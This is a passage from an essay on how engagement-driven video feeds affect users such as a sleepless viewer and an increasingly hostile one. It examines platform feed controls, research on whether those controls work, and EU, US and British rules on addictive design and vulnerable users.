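| Makes her wait ten minutes | 4 × 10 = 40 | 4 × 2 = 8 | 48 |

The delay is best here, but only if it deters her on at least 11 of the 16 impulsive nights. If it deterred her on only ten, the total loss would be 68, and refusing would be better. Refusing becomes the worst choice if she sometimes needs the app urgently. If being shut out when she had a good reason meant a loss of 50 each time, perhaps because a friend had sent her an address, the total loss from refusing would be 200. The app can avoid most of that loss by closing the feed and leaving messages open.

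Nobody yet knows how often a short wait deters people, and Nadia could use another app while she waits. Still, I think a short wait is the best default for adults who ask for a limit, with a full lock for those who choose one. Stricter limits could take effect at once and looser ones the next day. Nadia should also be able to cancel the whole arrangement with effect from the next day, so that no decision binds her for more than one night.

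It also matters who enforces the limit. Unlike Ulysses' crew, who gained nothing by untying him, a company that sells advertising gains when Nadia comes back. The maker of her phone or an independent app might enforce the limit more faithfully, provided that enforcer did not also profit from her viewing.

### The controls that platforms offer

*User Control*, a list of settings that Meta updated in March 2026, includes no binding time limit for adults. The "Daily Time Limit" is a reminder, and sleep mode only silences notifications. Most of the settings concern what people see. Users can mark a post "not interested", hide posts containing chosen words, pause suggested posts for 30 days, turn off political recommendations or switch to a chronological feed.

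Several companies also let people edit the topics that shape their recommendations. In December 2025, Instagram began showing users an AI-generated summary of the interests behind their short-video feed and letting them ask for more or less of any topic (Instagram, *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm*, 2025). By June 2026, the same control covered the main feed. Facebook has a similar list alongside the plain-language requests mentioned earlier. According to Hutchinson's *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls* (2026), Meta gives a newly added interest extra weight for a limited period.

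*What would you tell your algorithm (if it listened)?* describes a YouTube experiment in which people type what they want more or less of, and TikTok settings that let them adjust topics with a slider or reset the feed. Bluesky goes further by letting users switch to a different algorithm.

Instagram's list partly achieves what Ashton and Franklin proposed, because users can see and correct what the system has inferred. But it lets them say only what they want to see, not how they want to change. Nadia could ask for fewer quarrels, but not for a feed that becomes less gripping after midnight. Tom could turn off political recommendations on Meta's apps, but that would remove the careful posts along with the contemptuous ones. The companies also decide which requests to allow. Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026* (2025) points out that users couldn't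 ask Instagram's control for fewer adverts, and Bell's *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* (2026) reports that they couldn't ask for more posts from accounts they follow.

On Threads, people can request changes to their feed by writing a public post that begins "Dear Algo", and the app adjusts the feed for three days, according to Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026). This works well for someone who wants to follow a basketball game or avoid spoilers for a television series, but badly for a lasting meta-preference. Nadia would have to post about 120 times to keep quarrels out of her feed for a year, and her followers could see every request.

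### Whether the controls work

TikTok's "Not Interested" button can work well while someone keeps pressing it. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, tested it with automated accounts on the mobile app. They trained accounts to receive videos on cooking, fitness or sports betting, then copied each account's viewing history to new accounts so they could compare how different behaviour changed the feed from the same starting point. In an initial test, cooking made up 30.5% of the next 200 videos for accounts that kept watching cooking videos, 16% for accounts that skipped them, and 4.75% for accounts that pressed the button, about the same as for an account with no history.

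The accounts that pressed the button had watched each cooking video first, so pressing the button had more effect than watching. This matters for someone like Nadia, who may watch a quarrel and then regret it.

The effect did not always last. Kaplan and colleagues ran the full experiment 15 times, five for each topic. After 200 videos, they had some accounts stop rejecting the topic and start watching it again. They counted a relapse if such an account then received significantly more videos on the topic than one that kept rejecting it. Relapses occurred in 11 of the 15 runs for accounts that had only skipped videos, and in five of the 15 for accounts that had pressed the button.

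A relapse is not necessarily a fault. The accounts watched every video they received on the topic, and a person who did that with cooking videos might well have changed their mind about cooking. But someone who had tried to give up betting and failed could behave the same way. TikTok could handle the two cases differently by asking the user before it brought the topic back.

Real users may get weaker results than these accounts did, because they press the button less consistently and it is hard to find. They have to open the share menu or hold a finger on the video to see it.

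### How many people use them

*Fewer than half of social media users find content controls effective*, published by the British regulator Ofcom in 2024, reports that 26% of users had tried content controls at least once. Of those, 38% said their experience had improved and 44% said it had not changed. So only about one user in ten had tried a control and found that it helped.

More people say they would opt out of personalised feeds than seem to do so. In *Contesting personalized recommender systems* (2024), about 20% of 6,217 people surveyed in six countries said they would. When Twitter introduced its ranked feed in 2016, it reported that about 2% of users had opted out, according to *Twitter algorithmic timeline opt out rate*. The survey measured intentions, and the two figures come from different years and platforms, so we can't attribute the whole gap to people failing to act on their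 wishes. The 2016 article also notes that the setting was hard to find and that some users may not have known their feed had changed.

Companies could argue that low use of feed controls shows people are happy with their feeds. In September 2026, Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, said that when people turn off its recommendations, engagement can fall by half and satisfaction drops sharply. The Next Web's *Instagram’s head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm* replies that critics of these feeds want people to spend less time on them, and that Mosseri gave no figures for well-being or regret. The reply is fair, but it doesn't answer his point about satisfaction. Satisfaction may drop because a chronological feed is a poor alternative, since the accounts that post most often tend to fill it. People could dislike both feeds and want something neither provides.

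The design of a control also affects how much people use it. Instagram brought back a chronological feed in 2022 but made people choose it again each time. By contrast, *How to turn off recommendation algorithms on the main social media platforms*, from the Finnish fund Sitra, gives LinkedIn full marks for usability because its users can turn off personalisation temporarily or by default. In the small Compass trial, people refined their preferences far more often when the system suggested changes. Low use of a hidden setting is therefore weak evidence that people don't want it.

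### Why settings may leave the influence in place

Better settings might still leave most of a recommender's influence untouched. Suppose Nadia forbids a platform to use her personal data. Its recommendations would then be much less useful to her, so few people would make that choice, and the platform could still show her the videos that grip people most. If she instead adjusts every available setting, she can still express only a few wishes, and the system has to infer the rest from what other people watch. When she asks for more music, for example, it still decides which of a million music videos she sees. People who adjust their settings are also unusual, so a company can't safely use their choices to predict what everyone else would choose.

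People can choose well between products when they can tell how good each one is. This is harder when the harm is gradual or resembles a change of mind. Nadia knows when she has slept badly, but Tom could use his feed for years without finding out how it had affected him. Competition between feeds would help people leave one they knew was bad for them, but it would not reveal effects nobody could see.

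One proposal is therefore to have independent auditors look for those effects and report them. A platform could give them the evidence by running what the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) calls holdout experiments, which exempt a group of users from design changes for at least 12 months. The institute wants platforms to publish the combined results and submit to independent audits. Suppose 8% of 10,000 ordinary users say they are trying to cut back and failing, compared with 6% of 10,000 people in the holdout group. The design changes have then caused the problem for roughly 200 of the ordinary users. Nobody could say which ones, and Nadia could not learn about the effect from her phone's settings.

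A holdout of this kind measures only the effect of changes made to the feed since the holdout began. If the old feed was already making people hostile, both groups would be affected and the comparison would not show it. To measure the effect of the whole recommender, auditors would need a group with a very different feed, preferably including some new users who had never had the ordinary one.

Audits also depend on trust in the auditors. Most users could not check an audit, and a company that chooses and pays its own auditor may get a lenient one. Paying rival auditors to find mistakes in published audits might help, though users would then have to decide which expert to believe. The details are probably better suited to regulators or researchers, while users need only the main findings.

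### When the feed shapes the answers

Ashton and Franklin admit that a recommender could bypass their proposal by changing people's meta-preferences. They think these are more stable than ordinary preferences, but say nobody knows how hard they would be to change.

A system that has to respect meta-preferences while maximising engagement would have an incentive to change them. In the earlier example, a quarrel held Nadia's attention for nine minutes and a guitar lesson for three. If the system may not show her quarrels while she objects to them, it gains six minutes per video once she stops objecting. It could learn that people object less after watching cheerful jokes about being awake at 3 a.m. If it showed Nadia those jokes and she stopped objecting, quarrels would move from "guilty pleasure" to "righteous pleasure" in the table, and the system would be free to show them.

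A platform could reduce this risk by keeping users' answers about meta-preferences out of the data it uses to maximise engagement. It could also ask for these answers outside the feed, at a time of day the user chose, and keep a dated record. If Nadia said in January that she wanted to stop at midnight and says in June that she doesn't mind, the platform could show her the January answer before accepting the new one. But it should not hold her to the January answer for ever, because that would lock her in, as the initial objective does.

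Auditors could also test for the effect by asking people in the ordinary and holdout groups whether they wish they watched less. If that wish faded faster in the ordinary group while both groups watched just as late, the design changes would probably be making people more comfortable with a habit rather than helping them control it.

### Tom agrees at every level

Tom likes hostile videos, is glad he likes them, and says the feed has opened his eyes. His answers give the platform no reason to change what he sees.

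Asking about still higher levels of preference would not help. The philosopher Gary Watson objected to Frankfurt in 1975 that second-order volitions are only more desires, and asked what gives them any special relation to "oneself". Peeters's *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* describes how Frankfurt first said that a person can end the regress by committing decisively to one desire, and later admitted that this notion was "terribly obscure". If six months of the feed produced both Tom's contempt and his pride in it, the feed could also produce a third level of approval.

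Watson's objection also applies to Nadia, but it weakens her case less. Her wish to stop counts because she has held it for months, holds it when she is rested, and did not get it from a feed that profits from it, so it doesn't need extra weight for being a wish about other wishes.

Tom's account of how he changed may be more informative than his approval of the result. Frankfurt says that people can feel unfree even when their desires match their second-order volitions, if they realise that the match is not their own doing. Tom might feel this if he learned that the app had chosen his videos to keep him watching. He might keep his opinions about immigration but ask the app to choose political videos differently. The platform could then change the ranking without judging his politics.

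If he learns all this and still wants the same feed, the platform doesn't have his consent to make him more moderate. But his choice doesn't give the platform permission to harm others, because he has no right to consent on behalf of the people the videos attack.

Consent can settle more for Nadia because her midnight limit mostly affects her, she can understand what she is agreeing to, and she can judge the result the next morning. But consent can't settle what the app should do for users who never answer, and in Ofcom's research 74% had never used a content control. A company could ask a random sample of users what they want and make the majority's choice the default for everyone else. That would be reasonable, but a good guess about what people would agree to is not their agreement, so they would still need an easy way to change the default.

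## What the law requires and who has the authority to decide

Most people never tell a platform how they want to be treated, so somebody else has to set the defaults. Companies have mostly done this. In 2026, European regulators and American courts began to challenge the companies' choices, usually without asking the companies to identify which individual users need protection.

### The Digital Services Act

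Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), platforms assess their own risks and the European Commission, the EU's executive, checks their assessments. The strictest rules apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as TikTok, which has about 170 million.

Article 34 requires these platforms to assess every year the "systemic risks" that arise from how their services work and how people use them. Verfassungsblog's *Just One More Video…* (2026) explains that these include harm to civic discourse and elections, to minors, and to people's physical and mental well-being. Article 35 requires platforms to address these risks with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures, which can include changing the recommender. Under Article 38, they must also offer at least one version of each recommender that does not use profiling, meaning automated analysis of personal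 data to predict things such as a person's interests.

A platform can meet the first two duties without diagnosing anyone. For example, if many users were still watching at 1 a.m. and regretted it, the platform could turn off autoplay for everyone at that hour. Article 38 leaves the decision to Nadia, but she has to find the setting, and a feed of generally popular videos might keep her awake too.

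### The Commission's case against TikTok

On 6 February 2026 the European Commission announced its preliminary view that TikTok's addictive design breaches the DSA. According to *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), TikTok had not properly assessed how infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and its personalised recommender could harm users, and had disregarded possible signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night and how often people opened it. These signs reveal little about one person, as Facebook's own survey showed, but they are more useful for a whole population. If a redesign raised teenagers' night-time use by a fifth, TikTok would have a reason to investigate even if it couldn't tell which teenagers were in trouble.

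The Commission considered TikTok's time limits too easy to dismiss and thought its parental controls took parents too much time and skill to use. It wants TikTok to gradually disable features such as infinite scroll, introduce effective screen-time breaks, including at night, and adapt its recommender. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless".

The Commission's findings of 6 November 2026 concern the recommender itself. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that investigators examined roughly 20,000 videos, with advice from mental health professionals and specialists in system design. They chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day" clips, because officials believe such videos can do harm when repeated. The Commission said TikTok's attempts to vary the feed were ineffective,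 refreshing it helped only briefly, and the "not interested" button stopped working after a while. The tests with automated accounts described earlier partly support the finding about the button, which worked well until an account started watching the topic again.

The Commission wants TikTok to give more weight to users' explicit preferences, stop using viewing time to choose videos, and make its controls easier to reach (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). TikTok replied that the findings were "fundamentally inaccurate" and that it gives users direct control over what they see. TikTok can still contest both sets of findings. If the Commission confirms them, it can fine the company up to 6% of its annual worldwide turnover.

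If TikTok stopped using viewing time, it would remove a signal that mostly reflects what Nadia wants at 1 a.m., but it might then rely more on likes and comments. In the earlier example from X, the weight on replies put an angry post above a joke. Even if the feed followed users' explicit preferences, it would still need a limit on repetition, because someone with an eating disorder may ask for dieting videos.

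The Commission also wants TikTok to test its algorithm regularly, according to Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026). Such tests can put people at risk. Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old American, took his own life in 2022 after viewing a stream of content about sadness and suicide. Martin cites an internal TikTok review that found he was in a control group, about 10% of users, from whom the company had withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The holdout experiments that auditors want are safer when they withhold features designed to increase use. A platform should not withhold a promising safeguard from teenagers just to measure its effect.

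### Europe's rules on vulnerable people

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability, or a person's social or economic situation, if they materially distort behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A recommender that kept 13-year-olds awake by exploiting their immaturity might break this rule. Nadia is an adult who is vulnerable because she is tired, and the rule does not cover tiredness. Article 5 also bans purposefully manipulative techniques whoever the target is, but the same threshold of harm applies.

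The Digital Fairness Act could fit her case better, but it is only a proposal. The Commission published it on 11 November 2026, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have yet to take positions. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) reports that the proposal would count people as vulnerable if any "specific misfortune or circumstance" were serious enough to impair their judgment. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) points out that it would also treat continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision". A platform that manipulated Nadia into watching another video could then be treating her unfairly as a consumer, although she pays nothing. Courts would have to decide whether being tired at 1 a.m. is serious enough to make her vulnerable.

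The proposal would also let users turn off addictive features, according to *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026). Isola expected these controls to cover autoplay and infinite scroll. They would help people who know they have a problem, but the features would stay on for everyone else.

Two other articles would restrict targeted advertising aimed at minors and harmful personalised pricing aimed at minors or vulnerable adults. Both would apply only if the company knew with "reasonable certainty" that a customer belonged to the protected group. Under both articles, companies would not have to process extra personal data to find out. That limits surveillance, but it also lets a company avoid the duty by knowing little about its customers.

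### American laws and verdicts

California's SB 976 gives parents much of the authority over children's feeds. Stanciuc (2026), in *A California judge just called your feed a mirror, not free speech*, reports that the law bars platforms from sending minors a feed based on their past behaviour unless a parent gives verifiable consent. The law also limits a minor's default feed to an hour a day. By 2027, platforms must assess which users are minors.

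Meta, TikTok and YouTube asked a federal court to block the law, arguing that it violated their First Amendment right to free speech. On 5 August 2026 Judge Edward Davila refused because he thought they were unlikely to win. He accepted that a platform expresses a judgment when it bans posts about self-harm. But he thought a personalised feed only predicts what users will watch and is "merely a mirror" of their interests. The ruling was preliminary, so the companies can still pursue the case.

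In other American cases, juries and judges have had to decide whether a design has already done harm. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million to a young woman after finding that Meta and YouTube had designed addictive products that harmed her. In June the judge refused the companies' request to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). A trial can reveal far more about one person's history than a platform's logs can, but only after the harm has happened.

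In New Mexico's case against Meta, a jury found 75,000 violations of consumer law in March and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million. On 6 August Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Facebook and Instagram were also a public nuisance, because they "optimize engagement, including in ways that are detrimental to teenagers' health and safety" (quoted in MediaPost's *Judge Fines Meta $567M For Creating 'Nuisance'*). He ordered Meta to pay another $567 million into a fund to reduce the harm, including $420 million for treatment.

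He also ordered warnings and a limit of 90 hours a month on Facebook and Instagram combined for users under 18. PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) notes that these measures apply only in New Mexico and have no deadline, and that Meta plans to appeal. The limit is generous, averaging three hours a day. A 15-year-old who watched from 11 p.m. to 1 a.m. every night would use only about 60 hours a month. Teenagers in TikTok's test of its 60-minute prompt averaged about 54 hours a month on the app.

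The judge did not order Meta to change its ranking algorithms. The blogger rawveg (2026), in *Meta Pays 567 Million Dollars*, quotes the order as granting "no abatement relief relative to the design and implementation of Meta's algorithms". According to The Piñon Post's *NM judge slaps Meta with $567M child safety fund* (2026), the judge thought that ordering changes could conflict with the First Amendment and with Section 230, a federal law that generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. Yet he had rejected Meta's Section 230 defence against paying, because the state's claim was about design, not users' posts. PBS reports that he compared the platforms to factories and the harm to children to pollution. Meta must pay to address that harm but can keep its algorithms, although the prospect of similar judgments in other states may persuade it to change them.

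### The free-speech objection

Critics of the verdicts argue that courts cannot separate a platform's design from its content. Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) imagines an Instagram with the same autoplay and infinite scroll, but on which every video shows paint drying. Nobody would be addicted to it, so the harm must depend on what people post. If courts can treat every decision about how to present posts as product design, small forums could face lawsuits over how they sort threads, and Section 230 would protect almost nothing.

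The example shows that addictive design needs interesting content, but the design could still add harm of its own. Nobody would get hooked on a slot machine that never paid out either, yet the speed of the game can still affect how much people lose. If a platform showed the same videos to two groups of users, with autoplay for only one, any difference in lost sleep would come from the autoplay. The objection is stronger against rules about ranking, because ranking posts means choosing which speech people see first.

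Davila answered that an engagement-based ranking expresses no message. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court protected content moderation but did not decide whether algorithms that "respond solely to how users act online" are expressive. The mirror comparison is only partly right, because X's engineers decided how much a reply counted relative to a like, and X's feed changed its users' opinions. Davila could reply that a feed can influence people without expressing anything its owner believes.

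If courts accept that reasoning, governments will find it easier to restrict engagement-based ranking than to require something better. A platform that demotes contemptuous posts because it considers contempt bad for democracy is making the kind of value judgment the First Amendment protects. A state could perhaps order a platform to stop personalising a child's feed, but probably not to adopt a bridging algorithm.

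### How Britain treats gamblers

Unlike most of these rules, those of Britain's gambling regulator, the Gambling Commission, require online operators to monitor every customer for signs of harm from the moment the account opens, and to act when they find a risk. Operators must look at spending, time spent gambling, changes in behaviour, what customers tell them, and the use of tools such as deposit limits. Their response must be proportionate to the risk, and can range from sending a message to closing the account. If the signs are strong, they must stop marketing to the customer and act automatically. Staff must then review each case, and the customer can contest the decision.

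Under the same rule, a video app would have to detect Nadia's late nights and respond. The right to contest the decision would also protect the nurse who enjoys watching after a shift. But gambling companies have much clearer evidence of harm than an app that counts minutes, because they can see how much money a customer loses, and clinicians agree on a diagnosis of gambling disorder.

One of the gambling indicators would also work badly for feeds. If an app treated a self-imposed limit as a sign of harm, it would monitor Nadia more closely because she set a midnight limit. This might discourage some people from setting limits, which are among the few measures known to work.

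In addition to monitoring, Britain restricts online slot games themselves, which protects people whom the monitoring misses. It banned autoplay on these games in 2021, and since 2025 it has capped stakes at £5 a spin, or £2 for people aged 18 to 24.

### The privacy cost of finding the vulnerable

The rules differ in what a company has to know about each user.

| Rule | Whom it protects | What the company must know | Status in early December 2026 |
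|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, Articles 34 and 35 | Everyone | How groups of users are affected | In force; findings against TikTok are preliminary |
| DSA, Article 38 | Anyone who opts out of profiling | The user's choice | In force |
| AI Act, ban on exploiting vulnerabilities | People vulnerable through age, disability or circumstances | Whether its system exploits such groups | In force |
| Digital Fairness Act, off switch | Anyone who uses it | The user's choice | Proposed |
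| SB 976 | Minors in California | Age and parental consent | Judge refused to block it in August |
| New Mexico's 90-hour limit | Minors in New Mexico | Age, location and hours of use | Ordered, with no deadline; Meta plans to appeal |
| British gambling code | Customers who show signs of harm | Spending, time and behaviour | In force |

The EU's proposed KIDS Act, introduced in September 2026, would also set rules based on age. Martin reports that it would forbid platforms from recommending content to children based only on engagement. Age rules reduce privacy for adults as well as children, because a platform can't identify the children without checking adults too.

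Looking for compulsive users carries more risk. Suppose a video app with 10 million users adopted the gambling rule and used the detector described earlier. If 2% of users were compulsive, the app would flag 1.16 million people, 980,000 of them wrongly. It would also have to monitor the other 8.84 million. A leak could expose the flags to employers or insurers, and the company could use them to find the people who are easiest to keep on the app. The leaked Facebook document about stressed teenagers shows that the second danger is realistic.

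European data protection law lets companies process information about health or political opinions only on narrow grounds, such as explicit consent. A record that Nadia is probably addicted would arguably be health information, and a record that Tom is becoming an extremist would reveal his political opinions. A company that wants to help Nadia therefore has a legal reason, as well as a moral one, to ask her first. Her phone could also count her late nights without sending the total to the company.

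A rule that applies to everyone avoids most of these drawbacks. Verfassungsblog notes a consumer protection argument that anyone may be vulnerable online because of how services work. If so, a company can turn off autoplay at night without first identifying who is vulnerable. The nurse would have to press a button to see the next video, but that is a minor inconvenience compared with having her evenings monitored for signs of addiction.

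### Political polarisation among adults

None of these rules deals directly with an adult like Tom. The DSA's reference to civic discourse comes closest, but the two findings against TikTok concern compulsive use, mental health and body image. If TikTok stopped using viewing time, its political recommendations would change too. But Tom could still say he wants hostile videos, and in the Twitter audit, ranking by stated preferences did little to reduce attacks on opponents.

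Governments have good reason to be careful about regulating polarisation, even where the constitution allows it. An official who decided which political anger was unhealthy would often be judging anger at the government. Requiring platforms to identify users who were becoming more hostile would be worse, because it would create a list of citizens classified by political attitude.

The Commission could instead use Article 34 to make platforms measure whether their ranking increases dislike between political groups. The platforms could run experiments with consenting adults, as researchers did on X, and publish the results. If the ranking did increase dislike, the Commission would have grounds under Article 35 to demand a remedy, such as giving less weight to replies. That change would apply to every party's posts and wouldn't require anyone to know Tom's views.
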